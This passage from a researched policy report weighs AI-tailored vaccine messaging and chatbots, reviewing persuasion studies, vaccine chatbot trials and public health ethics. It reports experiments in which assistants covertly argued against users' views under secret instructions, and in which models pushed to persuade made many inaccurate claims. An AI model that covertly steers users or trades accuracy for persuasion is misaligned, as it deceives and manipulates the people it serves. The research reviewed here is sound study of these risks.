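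Comparisons between AI and human persuaders provide little evidence about tailoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found the two about equally persuasive across seven studies, but only one of those studies, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, gave the model personal data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which summarizes more recent work, reports that results are still mixed. Some tailored messages beat generic ones, while other large studies found that personal data added little to a strong generic instruction.

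### More facts, and more false ones

Instructing the models to use facts made their claims less accurate. Hackenburg and Tappin's team checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using a language model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and found that 81% were accurate. But when a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was told to persuade with information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. More than nine claims per conversation were therefore inaccurate. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

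Training had a similar effect. When the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive replies, open models became 2.32 points more persuasive and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. They estimated from all their results that a system built for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

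The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have depended on false claims. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points per claim, and accuracy seems to have suffered because the models were producing so many claims. A health department could therefore limit its system to statements staff have checked without necessarily losing much persuasiveness, provided it had enough of them. If it rewarded the system for every mind changed without checking what it told people, errors would probably increase.

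A short text has no room for 25 claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was 4.1 points more persuasive than elite debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's replies ran to nearly 300 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited its replies to about 50 words, sent at human typing speed, its advantage disappeared.

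Facts may also be a poor way to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In their second study, telling the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how to act and 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques. Across the strategies, changes in attitude did not predict changes in behaviour. The gains in signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause, much as vaccine reminders work best on people who are already willing. Signing a petition takes only a minute, and the researchers leave open whether the results extend to vaccination. But their finding weakens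 any inference about behaviour from the 0.43 points, which measure opinion, because personal data might affect behaviour more or less than it affects opinion.

### Donations and vaccine corrections

One of the few experiments to test whether AI tailoring affects behaviour measured donations. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg had each participant read a post for each of six cancer charities, then keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among them. GPT-4.5 had written half of the posts and people the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different person, so a religious, right-leaning older man might get a post meant for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

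In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and posts tailored to the wrong reader raised less. In the second, with 642, tailored posts did better, receiving 13.7% of a ten-cent bonus on average, while generic posts received 11.1% and posts tailored to the wrong reader 11.0%. The gain from tailoring was about a quarter of a cent per post. The charities were also competing for the same bonus, so a tailored post could do well by taking money from the others. That wouldn't help a health department, which needs more people to act in total.

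Participants also rated how persuasive each post was. Among the posts GPT-4.5 wrote for the second experiment, the tailored ones scored 4.93 out of 7, the generic ones 4.94, and those written for the wrong reader 4.55.

In *Generative AI for vaccine misbelief correction*, Lu (2025) tested whether tailored messages correct false beliefs about vaccines. The 1,435 American participants read a generic correction from a real campaign, one of two tailored corrections written with AI, or a message unrelated to vaccines. The correction designed for extraverts reduced false beliefs about as much as the generic one, and worked best on the more extraverted participants, but it did not improve general attitudes to vaccination. The correction designed for people with pseudoscientific beliefs failed to reduce false beliefs, and it sometimes hardened negative attitudes among those who held such beliefs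 most strongly. A health department would most want a special message for these people. Because the generic correction was not written with AI, the experiment cannot show whether the tailoring or the writing was at fault. It still shows that a department should test each version on its intended audience before sending it out.

### Better data or more practical help

Teeny and Matz, who study personalized persuasion, object that the disappointing trials used superficial data about people. They argue that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected no effect in their 2024 study because they gave GPT-4 ten simple facts, such as age and party, when a message's fit depends on personality and moral values. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that richer data or better models might produce a benefit. But they point out that party, race and age strongly shape political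 attitudes, and that these are the data campaigns have.

The *Levers* experiments answer part of the objection. The models were given each person's own explanation of their opinion, which is closer to what a good doctor would ask for than a personality score is, and the gain was still under half a point. Richer data is becoming available. *Tailored to you* (2026), for example, studies personal advice from assistants that draw on a user's earlier chats, which could reveal a fear of needles that no form had asked about. But better data helps only if different people need different arguments, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute this assumption.

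Fitting a message to someone's identity has not worked well for COVID-19 vaccines either. In *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, Reddinger, Levine and Charness (2022) tested this on 2,621 unvaccinated Americans who were Black, Latino, conservative, religious or parents. A Black participant might see a photograph of Kizzmekia Corbett, a Black scientist who helped develop a COVID-19 vaccine, instead of one of Anthony Fauci. Latino participants might see a *quinceañera* party, or a Spanish translation beside the English. Including more of these fitted elements made no detectable difference to whether people said they would get vaccinated.

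That result is weak evidence about the value of translation, because people who sign up for an English-language survey can presumably read English. These trials did not test translated messages on people who cannot read English and so need a translation to understand the message at all.

Fitting messages to practical obstacles is also promising. *Interventions for COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* describes the messages used in the trial of doctors' outreach to 8,287 older Black and Latino patients, in which a culturally adapted message did slightly better than a standard one. The adapted version added that the vaccine was free and available "regardless of your immigration status", and promised not to share personal information with outside agencies. These additions answer real worries well, but with fewer than 3,000 people in each group, the difference of 0.9 points could easily be chance. The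 message also went to whole groups, so many recipients did not have these worries.

*The Effect of Adding Physician Recommendation in Digitally-Enabled Outreach for COVID-19 Vaccination* tested something closer to individual help. Some patients in under-resourced communities got a text with a personal recommendation from their doctor, and some of them could also text back to ask about appointments or raise concerns. Neither feature measurably increased vaccination. But only 150 of the 1,650 patients got a text without either feature, so the trial could have missed a gain of several percentage points.

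Help from people may matter more than what a message says. In *Assessment of Digital and Community-Based Outreach Interventions to Encourage COVID-19 Vaccination Uptake*, Black and Hispanic patients made up a much larger share of those who came to a mass vaccination site through community organizations than of those who booked through the online patient portal. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so other differences could explain the gap, but better wording cannot remove the obstacle of booking through a portal.

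The strongest evidence on practical tailoring comes from the CVS booster trial. Its best message, which proposed an appointment modelled on the customer's last one, raised vaccination by at most 0.26 percentage points more than the other messages. In the city, that would mean up to 2,600 more vaccinations per million texts. A gain of that size would justify a message that costs almost nothing extra to write, but hardly a contract to profile a million people. The city would need about 72,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of even half a percentage point over a reminder alone. CVS had that many customers in its trial, but the experiments with AI-tailored vaccine messages have been far smaller.

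## Chatbots that talk people through a vaccination decision

Whoever sends a letter or text has to guess what is holding the reader back, whereas someone talking with a chatbot can raise the doubt directly and challenge the answer if it doesn't convince them.

In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave parents in China a chatbot that answered questions about the HPV vaccine, which protects against the virus behind almost all cervical cancer. The 1,051 parents who talked with it asked 16,950 questions, with a median of 12 each. Nearly nine in ten asked about safety or side effects, and more than two-thirds asked about age or eligibility. Parents also often asked what the vaccine cost, how to book it and whether it was available, so much of the chatbot's use was for practical information.

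The researchers built the chatbot on GPT-4 and connected it to a database of information from Chinese health authorities, which public health experts had checked. For each question, the program first searched the database and gave the relevant passages to the model to base its answer on. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes errors less likely but does not rule them out, because the model still composes the answer.

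### A chatbot against an official web page

In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) gave their chatbots a harder test than most studies do. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who had a child old enough for the HPV vaccine and who either said the child had not had it or did not know. One group saw no message. Another spent at least three minutes with their own government's material on the vaccine, which was 589 to 680 words long.

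The other two groups talked with GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The researchers instructed it to encourage vaccination and gave it the parent's main reason for not vaccinating, taken from an earlier survey. One version wrote in the model's default style, with long replies and bullet points. The other used a conversational tone and kept each reply to three sentences or fewer.

Before the trial, parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within 12 months at 27 out of 100 on average. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each approach raised that likelihood compared with no message. The later figures come from ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), a news report for medical professionals.

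| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Default chatbot | 0.48 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 | 0.11 | no clear effect |

The government material raised the likelihood by 13.5 points out of 100 at first and by 5.9 points after 45 days. The default chatbot did about as well as the material at first, while the conversational one did 5 points worse than the material. None of the three led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated or to click a link to book an appointment.

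The vaccination result is weaker evidence than it seems. Each group had only about 300 parents. If 2% of those who saw no message had vaccinated their child within 45 days, the trial could reliably have detected a rise only if the rate reached 6% or 7%. The 45-day period may also have been too short, because few families treat HPV vaccination as urgent and the researchers had asked parents about the next 12 months.

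The chatbots had each parent's main objection and still did no better than the government page, which was written for everybody. Perhaps the page already answered the common objections. It also held plenty of information, which seems to account for much of AI's persuasive power in the experiments on political opinion. A web page can hold as many facts as a three-minute chat. The default chatbot wrote 821 words per parent on average. The conversational one, which had the smallest immediate effect, wrote 373, well below the length of the government page. Three versions are too few to prove that length made the difference.

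However, the researchers paid people to read the web page, an advantage it would not have outside a trial. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, analysed 930 of the parents. Of the 271 given the government material, 265 said they had read it carefully. Outside a trial, many people might skip it, as most UCLA Health patients skipped the video they were texted. Parents in the earlier analysis also spent about 70 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the government material, although they could leave either after three minutes. A chatbot might therefore hold people's attention better when nobody is paying them, but this trial could not measure that.

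The same paper reports that a clinician read 50 chatbot replies that a language model had rated high on evidence-based information, and found them all accurate and appropriate. With a sample of 50, up to about 6% of such replies could still have been wrong.

### A chatbot against usual care

Hou and colleagues randomized 180 classes in ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui province. In half of the classes, parents of girls aged about 12 to 15 could use the chatbot for two weeks. In the other half, parents got only the usual local promotion of the vaccine. The analysis covered 2,671 parents.

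After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group (92 of 1,294) had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% (25 of 1,377) in the other group. But official records showed that only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other had received a dose. The rest were bookings, for which the study relied on parents' reports because the area had no single appointment system. The gain in recorded doses was 1.2 percentage points, about the same as from a text reminder during COVID-19.

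Some of the bookings will have led to vaccinations later, but two weeks was too short to see how many. Parents had to pay $48 a dose for a Chinese vaccine or $183 for the imported one that most preferred, and the wait for the imported one could be six months or more.

The chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. The share willing fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it. Parents who had the chatbot did learn a little, gaining 0.7 points more than the others on a ten-point test of their knowledge and ability to spot false rumours.

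The largest effect was on consultations with health professionals. In the chatbot group, 49.1% of parents consulted one about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% in the other group. This is reassuring in ordinary times, since a doctor or nurse can catch the chatbot's mistakes, but it could be a problem during an epidemic, when clinics have the least time. If 100,000 of the city's residents had access to the chatbot and responded as these parents did, clinics would face more than 30,000 extra consultations.

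It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the conversations. Coordinators sent a link every four days to the chatbot group but not to the other group. Hou and colleagues accept that these reminders may have kept the vaccine in parents' minds and raised interest by themselves.

### Why the two trials disagree

In *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, Scheffler quotes Sharath Chandra Guntuku, who was senior author on the three-country trial: "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." The comparison mattered in his own trial. Without the group that read government material, the trial would have reported that a three-minute chat raised intentions by up to half a standard deviation. Hou's trial had no such group, so nobody knows whether a link to a good web page, sent every four days, would have done as well.

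A trial can be biased towards the chatbot even when the comparison group gets reading material. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, an American trial by Xu and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intention to vaccinate by about 4 points out of 100 more than an official brochure did. Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure but spent an average of twelve with the chatbot.

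Time explains less of the difference between the Chinese trial and Sehgal's than it first seems to. Chinese parents had two weeks of access to the chatbot, compared with three minutes in Sehgal's trial, but the typical parent logged in once and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes. The two weeks did let parents ask questions as they occurred to them, talk the decision over at home and come back. Among those who interacted with the chatbot more than twice, 9.2% booked or vaccinated, compared with 4.5% of those who used it less. That gap may only show that parents who were already keen came back more often.

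The parents in the two studies also differed greatly, so Sehgal's chatbot had to change minds while Hou's mostly had to help willing parents act. Fewer than 5% of Chinese girls aged 9 to 14 had been vaccinated, so the unvaccinated included families who had never got round to it or were put off by the price, and about seven in ten parents were already willing to vaccinate. In the United States, where most of the parents in Sehgal's earlier analysis lived, about 60% of adolescents had been vaccinated. Parents of the rest were more likely to have doubts, as the starting score of 27 out of 100 in that analysis suggests.

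This may explain why the two trials had almost opposite results. In one, intentions rose but vaccinations did not, while in the other, bookings rose but willingness did not. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same split in their petition experiments, where the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters but the changes in attitude came mainly from everyone else.

Sehgal and colleagues suggest two further reasons. In surveys, trust in AI is more than twice as high in China as in the three countries they studied, and their trial ran in spring 2025, when the US government was spreading unreliable information about vaccines. Neither trial tested these explanations, and for the city, the timing of the campaign probably matters more. As with text reminders, a chatbot that worked well in the first weeks could have little effect months later, when more of the unvaccinated resemble the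 parents in Sehgal's trial.

### Chatbots for older people and for COVID-19

The best evidence that a chatbot can increase actual vaccinations comes from a trial of much simpler technology, *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers telephoned randomly chosen households in Hong Kong and recruited 374 people aged 65 or over who had never had the vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can cause pneumonia. The vaccine was free to them.

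Once a month for four months, the chatbot asked half of the participants whether they intended to get vaccinated within the next year and whether they planned to do so within a month. It showed those with no intention a doctor explaining the risk of the disease. Those who intended to but had no plan saw a video on safety, in which older people described their mild side effects. Those with a plan got the addresses and opening hours of nearby hospitals and ticked when and where they would go. Anyone in this group could also ask the chatbot questions, which it answered from a prepared list by matching keywords. The other half got a standard three-minute video each month covering the same main points, and staff answered their questions later.

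A year after the last session, 29.4% of the chatbot group had been vaccinated, compared with 18.7% of those sent the standard video. Everyone counted as vaccinated had sent in a receipt. The gain was nearly 11 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2 to 19. The result is striking because the control group also got regular messages and 62% of participants had started with no intention of getting the vaccine.

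Conversation may have contributed little to the result, since only 70 of the 187 people in the chatbot group asked a question. More of that group than of the comparison group completed at least one session (79.7% against 57.8%), and those who did saw material suited to their readiness for vaccination. In the city's terms, this was partly a declared-data message, because it was based on two questions the person had just answered. The trial cannot separate the effects of tailoring, quick answers and practical planning, but it suggests that asking people how ready they are could help more than giving them a freer conversation. The chatbot also had over a year to work, which an epidemic would not allow.

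Results for COVID-19 vaccines are less encouraging. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* (Lee, Dabak and colleagues, 2023) reports week-long tests of chatbots in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore in the first half of 2022, with people responsible for unvaccinated children or older relatives. Among Thai parents, 4% of chatbot users lost confidence that vaccines were effective, compared with 17% of non-users. But in Hong Kong, 26% of parents who used the chatbot became less accepting of vaccination for their child, compared with 12% of non-users. In Singapore, 29% of users lost confidence in the vaccine's safety, compared with 10% of non-users.

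The analysis covered only 748 of the 2,045 people who enrolled, and with so many separate comparisons, some differences would arise by chance. The setbacks in Hong Kong and Singapore and the improvement in Thailand are therefore weak evidence about whether chatbots backfire or help. The chatbot did not detectably change how many children had been vaccinated in any of the three places.

A later trial in Hong Kong drew on motivational interviewing, a method in which a counsellor listens and helps people find their own reasons to change. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (2025) covers 177 adults who had refused COVID-19 vaccination or accepted it only because of a mandate. Each week for five weeks, half of them worked through an hour-long online lesson and discussed it with a chatbot. The others got weekly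 messages with links to government websites.

Hesitancy did not fall more in the chatbot group than in the other group. Readiness to be vaccinated and trust in the government's vaccine information did rise more, each by about half a standard deviation by the end of the course. But the researchers removed what they call "the 30% top outliers" before analysing the results, which makes the gains hard to interpret. Also, few residents would sit through five hours of lessons during an epidemic.

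### Persuasion when people are listening

These results look modest beside AI's effects in other conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts, analysing 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on British political issues, a conversation with an ordinary member of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.9 points for professional canvassers, 8.3 for elite debaters and about 12.9 for AI. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group.

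AI also persuaded people to donate money. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children asked people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus, and an AI model made the same request. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also could not detect any effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. Fading matters less for a vaccine than for a political opinion, because the effect only has to last until the person gets one dose. The department would therefore have to offer an appointment at once. Even that may not be enough, since the parents in Sehgal's trial did not click on the booking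 link any more often after talking with a chatbot.

Hackenburg and colleagues name compliance with public health policy among the higher-stakes outcomes that still need testing. The human persuaders in their study were strangers to the participants, and the researchers caution that AI may have no advantage over someone a person already knows and trusts. A family doctor is the obvious example. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied (*r* = 0.05), so a health department could not rely on user complaints to find its chatbot's mistakes.

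All these people had agreed to a conversation for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion within conversations people were having anyway, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and, at the end, had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

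The open conversation shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction argued. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point, with a plausible range of -1.6 to 3.7. On a broader three-question measure, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth as large as the open one.

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen the subject because it touches on jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the assistant, but 40% of the group still never saw one. Rarity is not the full explanation, because the estimated effect on people whom the covert arguments did reach was 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open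 conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is a much weaker argument than a discussion of basic income itself.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Even among people who had an opening for such a remark within the previous day, however, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one.

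People who used the covert assistant were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A government that had AI companies slip vaccine arguments into everyday chats would risk putting people off the assistant for very little gain. This was not a direct test of the inferred-profile message, which is openly meant to get the driver vaccinated and leaves out only why he received that version.

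### Who would start the conversation

In an epidemic, people would bring up vaccination far more often than they bring up basic income. According to Penn LDI, nearly one in three Americans already turns to AI tools for health information and advice. Many of the city's residents would therefore ask about the vaccine without prompting, but probably through the assistant already on their phone. The department's own chatbot would have to offer them a reason to use it instead, such as access to local appointments.

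The vaccine trials are little help in estimating how many people would use a chatbot offered by a government. In China, 81% of the parents in the chatbot group used it, but teachers had recruited them, and they had agreed to take part and got regular reminders. The Hong Kong trial of older people also enrolled its participants by telephone, and most of them still never asked the chatbot a question. If a health department texted people who hadn't signed up for anything, a smaller share would surely use the chatbot.

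The citywide rise in vaccination equals the share of recipients who start a conversation multiplied by the rise among those who do. If 5% of recipients use the chatbot, vaccination among them has to rise by 20 percentage points to match a reminder that adds one point overall. If 20% use it, a rise of five points is enough.

If the whole effect in Hou's trial came from the parents who used the chatbot, then bookings and vaccinations together rose by about 6.5 percentage points among users, and recorded doses by about 1.5. If a tenth of the city's million used a chatbot that worked equally well, it would produce about 6,500 extra bookings or vaccinations, but only about 1,500 of these would be doses recorded within two weeks. The chatbot could still be worthwhile, since answering one more question costs very little once the system exists.

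The people who start a conversation will differ from the rest of the million. The driver might start one because he has a question and the answer could change what he does on Saturday. Someone who decided against the vaccine months ago has less reason to open a link from the health department, however persuasive the chatbot is. The chatbot would mostly reach people who are undecided or have a practical problem, along with some who would have gone to a clinic anyway.

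The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reports that Hou's team is adapting its chatbot for uses that include pandemic preparedness. Before relying on such a system, a city could run a test that none of these trials did: send everyone the same reminder with a clinic link, add a link to the chatbot for a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' vaccination records a month later.

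## Whether an emergency justifies it: harm to others, necessity and proportion

During epidemics, governments have closed workplaces, confined people to their homes and ordered them to get vaccinated. A text message seems mild by comparison, even if a program has fitted it to the recipient's fears. One argument for letting the state use such messages starts from that comparison:

1. A person who catches the disease can seriously harm others by passing it on.
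2. The state may restrict what people do in order to prevent serious harm to others.
3. Persuasion restricts people less than a mandate does.
4. So wherever the state may impose a mandate, it may use persuasion.

The second step is the harm principle from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". But Mill also thought a person's own good was a good reason for "reasoning with him, or persuading him". On this view, a health department can send the delivery driver a reminder or offer him a chatbot without an emergency, just as it can advise him about his blood pressure. The argument from mandates matters for methods that may not count as ordinary persuasion, especially the inferred-profile message.

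### Harm to others and harm to oneself

The strength of the first step depends on the disease and on what the authority is asking people to do. Someone who goes to work with an infection exposes colleagues who never agreed to the risk, whereas someone who skips a vaccine endangers others by failing to act, and only to the extent that the vaccine would have kept him from infecting them. Mill accepted that people can be answerable for harm they fail to prevent, but he wanted "a much more cautious exercise of compulsion" in such cases. The argument is therefore stronger for messages about isolation than for messages about vaccination.

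If a vaccine mainly protects the person who receives it, a government cannot justify tailored persuasion by pointing to harm to others. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, use "strong paternalism" for overriding a voluntary choice that puts only the chooser at risk, and they think it very hard to justify in a liberal democracy. Intervening is much easier to defend when the choice is not really voluntary, for example because the person is badly informed. If the driver refuses the vaccine because he has heard, falsely, that it causes infertility, correcting that belief leaves him better able to decide for himself. This defence does not cover a text that plays on his attachment to his family, because the text does not correct the belief.

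Officials may be tempted to define harm to others and non-voluntary choice too broadly. Almost any illness costs other people something, if only through hospital bills, and almost any refusal can look ill-informed to an expert. Childress and colleagues warn that such reasoning is sometimes a rationalization. They would require evidence either that the effects on others are large enough to warrant the intervention or that outside influences have made the choice substantially non-voluntary.

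American courts have had to decide whether a mandate must prevent harm to others. The Los Angeles school district required its employees to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Critics of such mandates argued that the vaccines did not prevent transmission. If so, requiring them would be paternalism, as Reason's *Upholding a Vaccine Mandate, the 9th Circuit Embraces an Alarmingly Broad Definition* (2025) explains. In *Health Freedom Def. Fund, Inc. v. Carvalho* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the policy based on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, a 1905 Supreme Court decision on smallpox vaccination. The Ninth Circuit read *Jacobson* to mean that a mandate is constitutional if officials could rationally have concluded that the vaccine protects public health and safety, whether or not it stops transmission.

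Two judges disagreed on this point. They would have applied *Jacobson* only to vaccines that prevent transmission and let the plaintiffs present evidence against the government's assumptions, according to a law firm's summary (LCW, *Ninth Circuit Upholds School District's Vaccine Mandate*). The plaintiffs then asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, and their lawyers filed a reply brief in April 2026 (Street and Howard, *Reply Brief for Petitioners*).

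Even if the majority is right, its ruling concerns what officials may order, and a message also makes claims. The text about a father who brought the virus home implies that the vaccine would have protected his family. If nobody yet knows whether the vaccine blocks transmission, that text is misleading, even if a mandate would be reasonable. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *Public Health: Ethical Issues* (2007), advises authorities neither to downplay nor to overstate the risks of an outbreak, and notes that the honest scientific answer is often "we don't know". The department can still recommend a vaccine while questions remain open, for example by telling the driver that it keeps people out of hospital, if trials have shown this.

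### Whether persuasion is the milder measure

The third step fits the Nuffield Council's "intervention ladder", a well-known ranking of public health policies. From the lowest of its eight rungs to the highest, the state does nothing or monitors the situation, provides information, enables people to change their behaviour, changes the default option, offers incentives, imposes disincentives, restricts choice, and eliminates choice. Higher rungs need stronger justification. A mandate with penalties belongs near the top, while all three kinds of tailored message belong near the bottom because the driver remains free to ignore them.

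But the ladder ranks policies by how much choice they leave, and the three designs differ in other ways. The Council deals with personal data separately, accepting that authorities may collect identifiable data without consent to control a serious infectious disease, but only to the minimum extent needed. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the Council's ladder treats every intervention as a loss of autonomy, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which an intervention can also increase it. A chatbot that answers the driver's questions about lost pay could then rank as increasing autonomy, and a text based on a secret profile as reducing it.

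A measure that burdens people less than a legitimate one can still be illegitimate if the state imposes it in a different way. A parliament may tax a tenth of everyone's income, but that doesn't entitle the treasury to take a dollar from people's bank accounts without telling them. Although the dollar is a much smaller loss, nobody voted on it and its owner has no chance to object.

The economist Edward Glaeser (2006) argues in *Paternalism and Psychology* that "soft" paternalism, which changes people's behaviour without changing their options, is harder for voters to control than taxes or bans. Voters can see the size of a tax or read the text of a ban, and can limit either in advance, but a rule about how far a message may go is much harder to write. Taxes and bans also provoke opposition from the people they affect, which restrains politicians, whereas successful persuasion reduces that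 opposition. Glaeser does not conclude that soft measures are always wrong, or even worse than hard ones. But AI tailoring makes persuasion harder to monitor, because a journalist who sees the driver's message learns little about the messages sent to the other 999,999 people.

Under international human rights standards, limits on rights must be open in a way that a mandate can be and a secret profile is not. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) interpret the main treaty on civil and political rights. According to Friedman and Gostin's *Human Rights Principles in Public Health Emergencies* (2023), 31 independent experts drew up the Principles in 1984, and they have since become an authoritative guide for courts and UN bodies. A state that limits a right must do so through a law that is clear, accessible and already in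 force. It must also let people challenge abuses, use no more restrictive means than its purpose requires, and bear the burden of justifying the limitation. UN guidance on emergency measures during COVID-19 set similar requirements.

A plain reminder does not limit anyone's rights, so it does not have to pass these tests. The message based on an inferred profile affects the driver's privacy, and he cannot challenge a profile he has never heard of. A legislature could meet some of the requirements by openly authorizing such profiling and giving people a way to contest it, but the driver would then know that the city might be profiling him.

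The Principles also list rights that no emergency can suspend, including freedom of thought. They do not define what violates that freedom, and it would be a stretch to say that one sentimental text does. Still, hidden persuasion is meant to influence what people think, whereas a mandate mainly limits what they may do, so the two cannot be ranked simply by how restrictive they are.

Mandates do not always live up to these standards either. Legal Newsline reports that the Ninth Circuit majority wrote that "alleged scientific uncertainty over a vaccine's efficacy is irrelevant under Jacobson", so an American who challenges a mandate by disputing the science may lose in court. The Siracusa Principles set a stricter test for suspending rights in an emergency, under which the authorities' own judgement is not conclusive. But Friedman and Gostin, one of whom helped draft the Principles, concede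 that governments which overstepped them during COVID-19 faced very little accountability. The remaining difference is that people know about a mandate, so they can organize against it, vote on it or look for another job. By the time of the ruling, the Los Angeles school district had withdrawn its mandate.

The argument also applies to fewer emergencies than it seems to. The Nuffield Council thinks vaccination backed by penalties is more likely to be justifiable for a highly contagious and serious disease such as smallpox, or when eradication is within reach. If the city's epidemic is milder, a mandate may be unjustifiable, in which case the argument does not support the inferred-profile message.

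### What necessity requires

Childress and colleagues set five conditions for a measure that infringes a value such as liberty or privacy. The measure must be likely to work, be necessary, and infringe as little as possible. Its benefits must outweigh the infringement, and officials must justify it publicly. To illustrate necessity, they argue that, other things being equal, an authority should offer tuberculosis patients incentives to finish their treatment before detaining them.

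That example depends on other things being equal. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, point out that the necessity condition can only be used to choose between equally effective measures. They imagine an education campaign that produces 10 units of benefit at a cost of 1, and a quarantine that produces 20 at a cost of 10. Education produces much more benefit per unit of cost but only half the total benefit, so the necessity condition can't be used to choose between them. A natural next step is to compare the quarantine's extra benefit of 10 units with its extra cost of 9.

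By the same reasoning, the city's inferred-profile message fails the necessity test if it gets no more people vaccinated than the plain reminder, which needs no profiling. If it gets 2,000 more people vaccinated, the department must still ask whether it could achieve that gain in a less intrusive way, such as a second reminder, a Saturday clinic or a declared-data message. The CVS trial suggests that it might, because the trial's best message outperformed its weakest by slightly more than that without any profiling.

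The department could also combine several of these measures. Allen and Selgelid argue that the condition should not force an authority to pick only one when different measures serve different purposes. For example, a reminder helps people who forget, and a Saturday clinic helps people who work all week.

Under another version of the condition, which Allen and Selgelid quote from the bioethicist Nancy Kass, authorities must choose the less burdensome option unless doing so would significantly reduce the benefits. Whether losing 2,000 vaccinations would be significant depends on how many deaths they would prevent.

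### The gain over a plain reminder

Suppose the reminder raises vaccination among the city's million adults by 1 percentage point, about what the COVID-19 trials found, and tailoring adds a further 0.2 points. Suppose also that every 2,000 vaccinations avert one death, counting both the people vaccinated and those they would have infected. The number of deaths averted is then

*D* = *N* × *g* / *k*,

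where *N* is the number of people who get the message, *g* is the gain in vaccination as a proportion, and *k* is the number of vaccinations needed to avert one death. The reminder produces 10,000 vaccinations and averts five deaths. Tailoring produces 2,000 more and averts one.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Deaths averted by the reminder | Extra deaths averted by tailoring | Total |
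|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Reminder adds 0.1 points | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reminder adds 3 points | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Tailoring adds nothing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tailoring adds 1 point | 5 | 5 | 10 |
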